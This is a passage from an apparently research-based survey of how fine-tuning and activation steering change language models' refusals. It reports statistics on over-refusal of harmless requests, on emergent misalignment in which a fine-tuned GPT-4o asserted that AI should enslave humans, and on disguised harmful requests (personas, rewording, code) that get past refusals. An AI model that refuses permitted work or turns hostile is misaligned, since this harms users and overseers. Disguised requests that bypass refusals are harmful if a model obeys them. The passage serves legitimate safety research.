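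The retain set fully restored Mistral's cybersecurity refusals, but recovered only 17 of the 57 points lost on bias and about a third of the loss on medical and legal questions. With the method that trained on compliant replies, the retain set restored the bias score almost completely, to 96%. But it also raised cybersecurity refusals to 99%, far above the original 67%, which shows that a retain set can itself cause spillover. In Qwen, cybersecurity refusals were originally at 93%, and recovered to 55% with one method and 75% with the other.

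The online post *Narrow finetuning is different* suggests why a retain set is needed. When researchers train on a single kind of data, most of the model's other behaviour doesn't affect the training error, so nothing stops it from changing. Developers who train on a broad mixture of tasks may therefore see less spillover than these experiments found. According to the post, customers often train narrowly when they adapt a company's model, as a security firm probably would.

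### Does overlap explain the side effects?

Mushtaq and colleagues looked for an explanation in the original models' activations. They recorded activations at the last token in layer 5 for 200 requests from each area and found the main direction along which the activations for each target area varied. They then measured that direction's cosine similarity to the activations for requests in the other areas. In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to the activations for safety requests, while the safety direction overlapped broadly with every other area.

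This resembles the pattern of side effects. Unlike the cosine between two directions, the measure can also account for asymmetric effects. It compares one area's direction with another area's activations, so the result can change when the two areas swap roles.

But two targets are very few, and the match is imperfect even for them. The safety direction also overlapped with the toxicity requests, yet Mistral's toxicity score fell by only 3.5 points. The researchers describe a "notable correlation" between overlap and side effects but do not calculate one. They used a single layer, chosen because earlier work suggested that models begin deciding whether to refuse around there. And the direction along which cybersecurity requests vary most may reflect their length or format, because it captures how those requests differ from one another, which need not be what distinguishes them from other requests.

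Another problem is that the safety category may overlap with others. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to sort requests from general benchmarks into areas, with only one label for each request. But a request to disable a hospital's computers could reasonably go under either safety or cybersecurity. If the safety set contained many such requests, training against safety refusals was partly training against cybersecurity refusals directly. The model's internal representations of the two areas would also be similar, because their datasets contained similar requests.

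### What would a stronger test need?

A stronger test would use many targets. Researchers would first measure the overlap between areas, then train against each area separately and compare the overlap with the damage. With two targets, a ranking by overlap has a 50% chance of matching a ranking by damage even if the two are unrelated. With five, that chance falls to 1 in 120, so a perfect match would be much more convincing.

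*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) ran a test of this kind on image generators, removing concepts such as snakes and cars and measuring how well the generators could still draw related things. In one group of five targets, averaged over four removal methods, preservation of related concepts fell as their estimated overlap with the target rose, as predicted. It was 65.0% for snakes, which had the least overlap, and 58.8% for cars, which had the most. The relation was weaker within each method, with rank correlations of −0.2 to −0.7, and three of the five averages were within a percentage point of each other.

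A test on refusals would need further precautions. The target areas should be about equally broad, and no request should belong to two of them. Training against each target should stop once refusals have fallen by the same amount, because longer training would probably cause more damage in every area. Researchers should repeat each run and choose the layers in advance. They should also check whether overlap predicts the damage better than something simpler, such as the original refusal rate. Mistral, for example, originally refused only 28% of privacy requests, so its privacy score could not have fallen by 57 points whatever the overlap.

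Researchers may be able to predict side effects before training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that a model's activations on test questions before narrow training could be used to predict how badly it would answer those questions afterwards. But an accurate prediction would not show that overlap causes the damage. To test that, researchers would have to reduce the overlap and see whether the side effects shrank.

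### Does safety have its own subspace?

If safety occupied its own part of a model, developers could protect that part while training the rest. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models with about one to seven billion parameters.

The researchers first subtracted each base model's weights from those of its finished chat version to find what the developer's later training had changed. For each table of weights, they ranked directions by how much of this change lay along them and treated the highest-ranked ones as a candidate safety subspace. They then trained the chat models further, either on mathematics problems or on harmful requests with harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay inside the candidate subspace.

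If the subspace were specific to safety, it would hold much of what the models learned from the harmful data and little of what they learned about mathematics. The table shows the share of each kind of learning that remained when the researchers kept half of the directions, using either the highest-ranked directions or directions from a random matrix. A share of 100% means the model improved at mathematics, or became more harmful, as much as it did with the whole weight change.

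| Model | Mathematics, top directions | Mathematics, random directions | Harmfulness, top directions | Harmfulness, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |

The top directions preserved more of both kinds of learning than random directions did in every model. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect, whether useful or harmful. But this advantage was larger for harmful learning in four of the five models, so the directions may have some special connection to safety, even though they are far from specific to it. The shares for mathematics are rough, because accuracy rose by only 7 to 23 points and the researchers rounded it to whole points.

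Next, they trained models on mathematics mixed with 20% harmful data and tried to remove only the harmfulness by subtracting the part of the weight change that lay in the candidate subspace. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Removing the top directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

The candidate subspace came from training the models to be both helpful and safe, so it might have mixed helpfulness with safety. The researchers therefore trained some base models only on safe replies and repeated the experiments, with similar results. They also compared the main directions of the weight changes. In the ordinary chat models, the changes from training on harmful data overlapped more with the changes from training on mathematics than with those that had made the model safe.

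In a comparison of activations, mathematics problems and two sets of harmful requests all overlapped more than they would by chance. In some cases, a harmful set overlapped more with the mathematics problems than with the other harmful set.

### Why a refusal direction can still exist

These results are compatible with those of Arditi and colleagues, because the two studies looked for different things. Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controlled refusal in 13 models and had little effect on most other abilities.

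Suppose two harmful requests have the activations (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and two harmless ones have (3, −1) and (−3, −1). Each pair spans the whole plane, so the two subspaces are identical and their overlap is 1. But the second coordinate perfectly separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones, and subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives (0, 2), which points along that coordinate's axis. A subspace that contains a vector also contains its negative, so comparing subspaces can't show that two groups lie at opposite ends of a direction.

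Another reason the results for weights differ is that a refusal direction describes how activations vary between requests in a finished model, while the directions that Ponkshe and colleagues ranked describe how training changed the weights. Many weights can affect the same activation direction, and each may also affect other behaviour. So it can be easy to change refusal in a running model but hard to find weight changes that affect only refusal.

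Ponkshe and colleagues say their findings are compatible with successful steering. In their view, steering shows that certain directions strongly affect refusal in a particular model, with particular requests, but not that those directions represent only safety or will still work after further training. So a security firm can't assume its model's refusals will survive new training just because someone has found a refusal direction.

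### Lost refusals and emergent misalignment

Mushtaq and colleagues call the side effects they found emergent misalignment, a term first used for a different effect. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. It then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, up from 0%, and asserted, for example, that AI should enslave humans. These models still mostly refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly hostile. A drop in refusals is therefore not enough to show emergent misalignment. Mushtaq and colleagues may have caused some emergent misalignment as well as fewer refusals, since training against warnings about wall sockets resembles training on bad advice, another known cause of emergent misalignment. The two effects may also be connected inside the model.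 *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that training which caused emergent misalignment strengthened features for requests to bypass a model's restrictions and weakened features for refusal. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) keep the effects apart in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* by measuring refusals and general ability separately from eight kinds of misaligned behaviour.

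One possible cause is that narrow training strengthens a kind of character the model can already represent. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found a subspace in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that distinguished a reckless speaker from a careful one, even when their words were identical. Projecting this subspace out of the activations during training on bad advice reduced broadly misaligned replies from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out a random subspace made almost no difference. But it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the effect wasn't specific to broad misalignment. Keeping weight updates out of the same subspace had no effect, which fits the distinction between activations and weights in Ponkshe and colleagues' results. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found some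 evidence of shared components. They trained three copies of a small model, each on bad advice about medicine, finance or sports. Three of the five attention heads (separate units within the attention part of a layer) that contributed most in each copy were the same in all three. However, *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that the misalignment directions from different datasets were nearly perpendicular, which is evidence against a single shared cause. An earlier study, though, had reported cosines above 0.8.

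### When later training resembles the safety data

Companies can also accidentally weaken a model's refusals while training it for an ordinary task. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this weakening depends on how closely the new data resemble the examples that originally taught the model to refuse.

They trained Llama 2 base models on ordinary instructions and refusals of harmful requests. For each later task, they chose the refusal examples whose activations were most or least similar to those for the task's data. They then trained the models on the task and measured how often they replied unsafely to harmful requests. When the task was to summarise chat messages, the percentages of unsafe replies were:

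| Model | Refusal examples | Before the task | After the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5,000 most similar | 7.0 | 39.0 |
| | 5,000 least similar | 6.7 | 35.7 |
| | All 7,774 | 3.3 | 29.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,000 most similar | 16.7 | 80.3 |
| | 5,000 least similar | 10.3 | 70.0 |
| | All 7,774 | 9.0 | 53.3 |

The dissimilar examples led to fewer unsafe replies in 15 of 16 comparisons, which covered four tasks, two model sizes and two amounts of refusal data. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly consistent, but its size is less certain. The paper's main result is a difference of 10.3 points, for the 13-billion-parameter model in the table. The figures for the similar and dissimilar sets before the task training are averages over models prepared for the four tasks, and they already differ by about six points. Similarity may therefore have had a smaller effect on how well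 the refusals lasted than the main result suggests.

The amount of refusal data mattered more. Using all the examples instead of only the 5,000 least similar ones lowered the rate of unsafe replies by 6 points in the smaller model and nearly 17 in the larger one. Even with all the examples, training on chat summaries greatly increased unsafe replies.

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that when later training data resemble the data used to teach refusals, both activate the same internal features, so the later training changes the weights that produce refusals. Gradient similarity can spread refusals to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and it would spread the loss of refusals in the same way. Training a model to answer those harmless requests can reduce over-refusal, but it can also weaken justified refusals that depend on the same features.

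A security firm's training data would resemble the cybersecurity requests that a model learned to refuse, so training on it might be especially likely to weaken those refusals. But Hsiung and colleagues' main results combine all kinds of harmful requests into one score, so they do not show whether refusals about privacy or violence would weaken as much.

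## Can steering change one refusal and leave the others alone?

Steering along one direction also moves the activation along every direction that overlaps with it, so using it to change one kind of refusal may change others. A developer might still prefer steering to training because they can switch it off, vary its strength or apply it only to certain requests.

### How far does a push along one direction move another reading?

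As in the French and cooking example, the side effect is the size of the push times the cosine between the two directions. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, reported a cosine of 0.41 in Llama 3.1 8B between the direction for correctly refusing harmful requests and the direction for over-refusal. At that cosine, a push of 10 units along one direction moves the activation 4.1 units along the other.

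How much steering weakens the refusals that should stay depends on which direction the developer uses. Lowering the over-refusal reading by 10 units along its own direction also lowers the harmful-refusal reading by 4.1. To get the same 10-unit drop by steering along the harmful-refusal direction, the developer would have to move 10 / 0.41 = 24.4 units, which would lower the harmful-refusal reading by 24.4, about six times as much.

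This calculation covers only the layer where the push happens. Suppose a unit in a later layer computes max(0, reading − 5) and its output makes a refusal more likely. Lowering the reading by 4.1 reduces the unit's output from 7 to 2.9 for a request that started at 12, and from 3 to 0 for one that started at 8. For a request that started at 4, the output stays at 0. The same push can therefore weaken one refusal, remove another and leave a third alone. In Hewitt's experiments, one vector had four different effects at four strengths, which shows how far real models can depart from the simple calculation.

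### Over-refusal depends on the task

Maskey, Dras and Naseem gave Llama 3.1 8B five tasks: judging a text's sentiment, translating it, rephrasing it, answering questions from supplied documents, and decoding simple ciphers. Some of the texts were alarming, such as "How to kill a person?" If the model refused to say whether that text was positive or negative, the researchers counted this as over-refusal, because labelling its sentiment doesn't help anyone kill.

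In the middle layers, activations grouped mainly by task. Requests that the model wrongly refused were closer to requests it answered for the same task than to harmful requests it refused. The shift from answering to wrongly refusing was small and its direction varied by task, whereas for harmful requests one direction worked across tasks.

The researchers also found that it took more directions to account for 80% of the variation among activations for over-refusals than for correct refusals. This is weaker evidence, since the number of directions also depends on how varied the refused texts were.

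They then compared two ways of reducing over-refusal. One projected out the direction for refusing harmful requests, whatever the task. The other came from Maskey, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *SafeConstellations*, who found that the activations for each task follow a characteristic path through the layers, with a predictable shift when the model refuses. Their method guides activations back towards the path for answering, and only on tasks prone to over-refusal. The percentages of requests that the model refused were:

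| | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55 | 65 |
| One direction for all tasks | 25 | 20 |
| Adjusted to the task | 0 | 30 |

Steering with the single direction reduced over-refusal by 30 points and correct refusal by 45. The task-conditioned method reduced over-refusal more and correct refusal less, but it still eliminated more than half of the correct refusals. Maskey and colleagues recommend such methods only for tasks a developer has already identified as harmless.

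The main results come from one model and only 48 over-refusals, all in translation or sentiment analysis. A larger comparison, covering 12 tasks and two more models, supports the idea that the task matters. Llama refused 24% of harmless requests to pick out keywords but only 1.6% of requests to label parts of speech. The geometry was less consistent. In Llama, the best single direction captured 80% of the set of harmful-refusal directions and 47% of the set of over-refusal directions. The figures were 79% and 75% in Qwen2.5 7B, and 74% and 67% in Gemma 3 4B. The cosine between the directions for the two kinds of refusal was higher in this comparison, at 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma. A push of 10 units along one direction would then move the reading along the other by 6.7 units in Llama and 9.0 in Gemma, instead of 4.1.

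Steering can be more selective when one kind of refusal comes from safety training and the other from an instruction. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of harmless questions by models told to refuse everything. In two models, projecting out one direction stopped most refusals of harmful requests but did not reliably stop the instructed refusals. Even five directions fitted to the instructed refusals did not fully control them.

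### Making the over-refusal vector perpendicular

If two directions overlap, a developer can subtract the shared part before steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, did this with an over-refusal vector w and a true refusal vector r, which came from harmful requests. If r has length 1, the new vector is

w′ = w − (w · r)r

Since r and w have a cosine of 0.41, we can choose coordinates in which r = (1, 0) and w = (0.41, 0.91). Subtracting from w the part it shares with r leaves (0, 0.91), or (0, 1) after rescaling. A push of 10 units along this new vector moves the activation 9.1 units along w, which is 9% less than a push along w itself would. It doesn't move the activation along r, so there is no immediate spillover.

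The researchers tested each vector by projecting it out of Llama 2 7B. The percentages of requests that the model then answered were:

| Vector projected out | Harmful requests | Difficult OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 14.8 |
| True refusal | 93.0 | 100 |
| Over-refusal | 46.1 | 100 |
| Over-refusal, made perpendicular | 3.1 | 65.6 |

The original over-refusal vector contained much of what the model uses to refuse harmful requests. The perpendicular vector had little effect on those refusals but still removed more than half of the over-refusals. In four other models, the perpendicular vector raised the answer rate by 13 to 26 points on OR-Bench prompts and by at most three points on harmful requests.

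Some over-refusals depend on the overlap between the two vectors, so the perpendicular vector can't remove them. Llama 2 7B still declined to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, which the researchers attribute to a feature for violence that harmful requests also have. The model answered when they subtracted only part of the overlap. In the numerical example, subtracting half leaves a vector with a cosine of about 0.22 to r, so a push of 10 units moves the harmful-refusal reading by 2.2. As this predicts, keeping more of the overlap also increased the number of harmful requests the models answered. The increase was smaller in Llama 2 13B, where the two vectors seem to have been better separated from the start.

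### Steering only when a condition is met

Another approach is to leave the vector alone and control when it acts. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) use one vector to recognise a class of requests and a second to produce refusals:

new activation = old activation + switch × strength × refusal vector

The switch is 1 if the activation matches the class, and steering then applies the refusal vector at full strength. Otherwise the switch is 0 and the model runs exactly as before, no matter how much the refusal vector overlaps with other directions. Specificity therefore depends on how well the switch classifies requests.

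Adding the refusal vector without a switch made models refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. With the switch, the open model Hermes 2 Pro went from refusing 19.3% of harmful requests to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Two other models improved in the same way. But the harmless requests were ordinary instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, so the result doesn't show whether harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process, would trigger the switch.

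The researchers also made separate switches for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and planning crimes. To get comparable examples, they rewrote the same ordinary instructions to fit each subject. They could add refusals for one subject, or make a model answer on one subject and refuse everything else. Restricting a model to one subject worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because hate speech differed more in meaning from the other subjects. Rules that added some refusals while removing others sometimes conflicted, which made the added refusals less reliable.

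Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested this kind of switch against a wider range of side effects. They steered three models to change refusal, hallucination or bias, and measured the effects on other behaviours, including sycophancy, moral judgement and political views. They scored the side effects as

√(average of the squared changes)

so that a rise of 10 points in one behaviour and a fall of 10 in another give a score of 10, where a plain average would give zero.

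For refusal, the switch kept the intended effect of unrestricted steering with much smaller side effects. It worked poorly for bias, where it switched on too often because the test prompts resembled the ordinary instructions the researchers had used to calibrate it. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering against one kind of hallucination also made the model answer some harmful requests, even with the switch.

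A switch can't help when a defender and an attacker ask for the same analysis of malicious software, because the model's activations will be the same for both requests unless something else in the conversation distinguishes them.

### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, argue that researchers often call steering precise after checking only that the model remains fluent and knowledgeable. They distinguish three kinds of specificity:

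- General specificity means that steering preserves unrelated abilities, such as mathematics and fluent writing.
- Control specificity means that it preserves closely related behaviour. If the aim is to reduce over-refusal, the model should still refuse harmful requests.
- Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also survives unusual conditions, such as when someone disguises a harmful request to get past the model's safeguards.

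The study tested five steering methods on four models with two to eight billion parameters. Every method used examples of correct refusals to help preserve that behaviour. The first row below gives the original scores of Llama 3.1 8B as percentages, and the other rows give the changes in percentage points. For the safety score, a separate model judged whether the replies were harmful.

| Method | Answers to OR-Bench | General knowledge | Safety, ordinary harmful requests | Safety, disguised harmful requests |
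|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43 | 55 | 97 | 55 |
| Difference in means | +15 | −7 | −4 | −28 |
| Linear probe | +32 | 0 | −10 | −30 |
| Vector optimised on good replies | −21 | −8 | +1 | −19 |
| Probe combined with optimisation | +5 | +3 | −3 | −23 |
| Perpendicular vector | +57 | −1 | −3 | −25 |

The perpendicular vector looks excellent by the first two standards. It raised the model's answer rate on OR-Bench by 57 points, to 100%, and lowered its safety score on ordinary harmful requests by only three points. But it lowered the safety score on disguised harmful requests from 55% to 30%. Answering every OR-Bench prompt may also mean that the model has become too permissive.

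With the perpendicular vector, safety on disguised requests fell less in the three other models, by 9 to 12 points. This score fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 points.

Why would a vector that protects ordinary refusals weaken these? Goyal and Daumé plotted activations from Qwen2.5 7B and found that disguised harmful requests lay much closer to harmless requests than undisguised ones did. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two perpendicular readings, one for harm and one for alarming wording, is above 1:

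| Request | Harm | Wording | Total | Total without wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful request | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Harmless look-alike | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Disguised harmful request | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

At first, the model refuses the harmless look-alike, the ordinary harmful request and the disguised harmful request. Projecting out the wording direction makes it answer the look-alike, as intended, and it still refuses the ordinary harmful request. But it also answers the disguised request, even though the harm reading for that request hasn't changed. The disguise had already lowered that reading so far that the refusal depended on the wording, which also caused the over-refusal of the look-alike.

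The plot shows only two dimensions of one layer in one model, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers found a similar weakness in a second experiment, where they steered models to rely on a supplied text when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The steered models remained accurate without a supplied text, but were misled more often by irrelevant or false text.

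### Can the safety cost be removed?

Steering can also weaken refusals when it is meant to change a different behaviour. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering towards sycophancy generally made models easier to manipulate into giving harmful replies, while steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them harder to manipulate. The second result is hard to explain by what the behaviours mean, so the researchers suspect the cause is how the steering vectors overlap with the directions for refusal.

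If that is right, removing the refusal direction from a steering vector should restore safety. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tried this with vectors for three behaviours: power-seeking, self-awareness and accepting correction. They compared it with removing a direction that they had learned by optimisation. The optimisation rewarded keeping refusals of harmful requests, with limits on how much the intended effect could change and how often the model could refuse harmless requests. The average percentages of harmful requests that received unsafe replies, mostly under adversarial conditions, were:

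| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Removing the usual refusal direction helped little in two of the three models. This fits Ong and colleagues' finding that a vector's cosine with the refusal direction doesn't reliably predict its effect on refusals. Removing the learned direction brought the rate of unsafe replies close to or below its original level and mostly preserved the intended effect. The rate also fell to this level under kinds of attack that were not used in the optimisation.

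These results are more encouraging than Goyal and Daumé's, but Li and Kasneci were steering behaviours other than refusal. When steering targets refusal, the intended effect and the loss of safety may depend on the same features. *OPIUM* (2026) reports such a trade-off in Qwen2.5 7B. Adding a refusal vector reduced harmful compliance from 32.5% to 14.1%, but full answers to harmless requests fell from 56.3% to 38.4%. A vector optimised for both aims raised full answers to 61.3%, but harmful compliance rose back to 27.5%, so nearly three-quarters of the safety gain was lost.

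### What would a fair test include?

Researchers have to report results by subject to show that steering changed one refusal and left the others alone. Goyal and Daumé's safety scores combine all harmful requests. If those requests covered ten subjects equally, an average loss of three points could mean a loss of three points in every subject, or 30 points in one and none in the rest. A table of cross-effects would show which of these had happened.

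For each subject, the test needs harmless requests, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and harmful requests in both ordinary and disguised forms. Some of the disguises should be new to the method, as in Li and Kasneci's experiments, because a vector tuned against known disguises may fail against others. Researchers should also use separate examples to choose the steering strength, so that they don't pick whichever setting happens to score best on the test.

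Researchers should compare methods at settings that give the same benefit. In Llama 3.1 8B, the perpendicular vector and the probe combined with optimisation lost about the same on disguised requests, 25 and 23 points, but the first gained 57 points on OR-Bench and the second only five. It would be more informative to adjust both until they gained, say, 20 points, and then compare their losses. Researchers should also test several steering strengths, since the 11 refusal directions that Joad and colleagues compared differed at moderate strengths but became hard to tell apart at high ones.

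A good control for steering is an equally large push along the ordinary refusal direction. *EmoRSS* (2026), which studies harmless requests that models refuse because of emotional wording, compares its method with this and two other controls. In both models tested, its vector reduced the tendency to refuse more than any control did, without making the models answer harmful requests more often. But actual refusals of harmless requests fell by only 0.52 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.17 points in Qwen3 8B.

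Finally, the test should cover behaviour with no obvious connection to refusal. When Siu and colleagues steered models to refuse less, sycophancy and attempts to prolong conversations got worse, while average side effects on reasoning stayed below two points. Researchers who checked only knowledge and mathematics would have missed those changes.

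## Can training separate concepts that overlap?

Training can change a model's representations, while steering has to work with whatever overlap they already have. But ordinary safety training may not separate overlapping concepts well. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 models and found that they often failed to separate opposed moral categories internally. Training models to give the right answers left this largely unchanged, while training their representations made them more robust to adversarial prompts.

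A developer can retrain a model to represent harmless requests differently from the similar-looking ones it refuses. The developer can also train the model to name what is harmful in a request before it replies, or make its refusals depend more on whether it classifies a request as harmful. More drastic options are to choose where in the model a concept will be stored before the model learns it, to remove dangerous knowledge, or to leave some decisions to a separate program.

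### Moving look-alikes away from refusal

*Just Enough Shifts* (Dabas, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACTOR, a method that reduces over-refusal by changing the weights of a single layer. Like Lu and colleagues' contrastive stage, ACTOR trains on activations instead of replies. It lowers the activations of harmless requests along the refusal direction and raises those of harmful ones, by an amount that depends on how far each activation already extends in that direction.

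Suppose a model refuses any request with a refusal reading above 4. An ordinary request has a reading of 1, two harmless look-alikes have readings of 5 and 7, and a harmful request has a reading of 10. If training aims to halve the harmless readings and raise the harmful one by half, the targets are 0.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 15. The model should then answer both look-alikes. Lowering every harmless reading by 3.5 would also bring the look-alikes below 4, but it would move the ordinary request, which the model already answered, from 1 to −2.5. When Dabas and colleagues trained with equal shifts, the model produced nonsense.

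The shifts are only roughly "just enough". In the example, the look-alikes' readings needed to fall by 1 and 3, but halving lowers them by 2.5 and 3.5. The researchers also measured the smallest shift that made Llama 2 7B answer each look-alike. The size of that shift had a correlation of 0.63 with the refusal reading, so the reading accounted for about 40% of the variation in the shift needed.

They tested three models on five sets of look-alikes and one set of harmful requests. The results, in percentages, were:

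| Model | Look-alikes answered, before | Look-alikes answered, after | Harmful requests refused, before | Harmful requests refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 90.7 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 60.5 | 84.1 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 71.8 | 77.0 | 94.0 | 92.5 |

The paper reports the first result as a 47% improvement relative to the starting rate, which is a gain of 29 percentage points. Gemma gained only five points and lost more safety than either Llama model. General knowledge scores hardly changed in any of the three models.

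Supervised fine-tuning raised Llama 2 7B's answer rate to 81.3%, while the model refused the same 99.0% of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues' perpendicular steering vector did better, at 86.4% and 99.4%. But when Dabas and colleagues recalculated that vector from a different set of look-alikes, the answer rate fell to 63.9%, barely above the original model's. ACTOR recalculates the refusal direction during training, and its results varied less when the researchers changed the harmful requests used to find the direction.

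Four of the five tests used different prompts from the 100 look-alikes in training, but drew them from the same datasets. On the fifth, whose dataset was not used in training, Llama 2 7B improved from 76% to 93.7% and Gemma from 74% to 78%. The safety test is a bigger weakness, because its harmful requests were not disguised. Goyal and Daumé found that steering can weaken refusals of disguised harmful requests while barely affecting refusals of undisguised ones. ACTOR could have the same problem, since it also teaches the model to treat some alarming requests as safe.

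### Naming the concept before answering

In the earlier example with two numbers, nothing in the harmful prompt indicated whether its wording or its intent was the reason to refuse. A written explanation could supply that information.

Concept Concentration (COCA) trains models to reason explicitly about unsafe concepts before replying. In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite the refusals in a training set. In the rewritten examples, the model reasons about the request, names any unsafe concept, checks whether it is a reason to refuse, and then replies. When asked how to evade the police, for example, it identifies "evading law enforcement" before declining.

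*Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, the final version of the work, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It attributes the failure of interventions on activations mainly to the entanglement of harmful and harmless concepts. COCA made several such interventions more effective against disguised harmful requests, including kinds of disguise not seen in training, and the models still did well at mathematics and programming. But few mathematics or programming problems sound harmful, so they are a poor test of over-refusal. A model could still mistakenly name "violence" as the unsafe concept in a question about killing a Python process, and refuse to answer.

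COCA also makes the model write more before it answers, and someone has to produce the explanations used in training. Unlike ACTOR, it does not specify how the model's activations should change.

### Can a harmful concept be erased without loss?

Yang and colleagues support their method with a mathematical argument that a developer can erase a harmful concept without losing useful information if the model encodes it linearly, but not in general.

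The linear half comes from earlier work by Nora Belrose and colleagues. An eraser replaces each activation a with Pa + b, where P is a matrix and b a vector. If the new activations have zero covariance with the concept's label, no linear probe can use them to detect the concept. For a concept that is either present or absent, zero covariance means that the average activation is the same in both cases. Belrose and colleagues derived the eraser that achieves this while changing the activations as little as possible on average.

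Yang and colleagues describe the result as making the activation independent of the concept, which is too strong. Suppose harmless requests have a reading of 0, while half of the harmful ones have a reading of 2 and the other half −2. Both groups have an average of 0, so a linear probe finds nothing. But two units in a later layer could calculate

max(0, reading − 1) + max(0, −reading − 1)

which is 1 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) makes the same point about linear erasure in general: a non-linear probe can still recover the concept.

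The other half of the argument requires the new activation to carry no information about the concept. Yang and colleagues assume that the original activations have finite variance and carry some information about the concept, and they measure damage by the average squared distance between the old and new activations. They prove that the least damaging eraser replaces every activation with the average activation, which would destroy everything else the model had represented.

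A small example contradicts the theorem as stated. Let each activation have a harm reading and a cooking reading, each equally likely to be 1 or −1 and independent of the other. Setting the harm reading to 0 erases harm completely, leaves the cooking reading unchanged, and moves each activation a squared distance of 1. Replacing every activation with the average, (0, 0), is the best eraser according to the theorem, but it moves each activation a squared distance of 2 and erases cooking as well.

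Correlated concepts are hard to separate. For example, a model's activations might record whether a request is alarmingly worded and whether it is harmful, and the two might match in 90% of requests. Anyone who could still read the wording from the activations could then guess harmfulness correctly 90% of the time, so perfectly erasing harmfulness would also require removing or scrambling the information about wording. Avitan and Goldberg (2026) argue in *MANCE* that erasing one concept often damages others because of this kind of correlation. Their method limits the damage by keeping the changed activations close to those that natural inputs produce. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives perfect erasers and limits on how much other information can survive. How much useful information a developer must lose therefore depends on how strongly the harmful concept is correlated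 with the useful ones.

Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that COCA gathers a harmful concept into a linear subspace. They model the network as having one output that identifies the concept and another that chooses the reply, based partly on the first. At the end of training, the covariance between the activation and the concept's label points along the first output's weights. But the covariance with a single yes-or-no label is always a single direction, even if the model also encodes the concept non-linearly. In the example with readings of 2 and −2, the covariance would be zero. The researchers also acknowledge that a real language model doesn't have two such outputs. The proof therefore adds little to the evidence for COCA, which is its performance against disguised requests.

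### Tying refusal to harm

Sometimes the aim is to link concepts rather than separate them. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *HARC*, from researchers at Microsoft and two Chinese universities, describes a way to train models so that the two occur together.

The researchers first measured both readings for disguised harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B had answered. Requests that gave the model a persona to play had a high harm reading but a low refusal reading. Reworded requests had the reverse, and requests disguised as computer code had low readings for both. The reworded requests succeeded despite their high refusal reading, which suggests that the refusal direction doesn't fully determine whether a model refuses. For the persona and reworded requests, both readings were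 high once the model had begun to write its harmful reply, but that was too late to stop the reply.

HARC therefore trains the readings at two stages, at the end of the request and during the first part of the reply. For a harmful request, the training penalty is

max(0, m − harm reading) + max(0, m − refusal reading)

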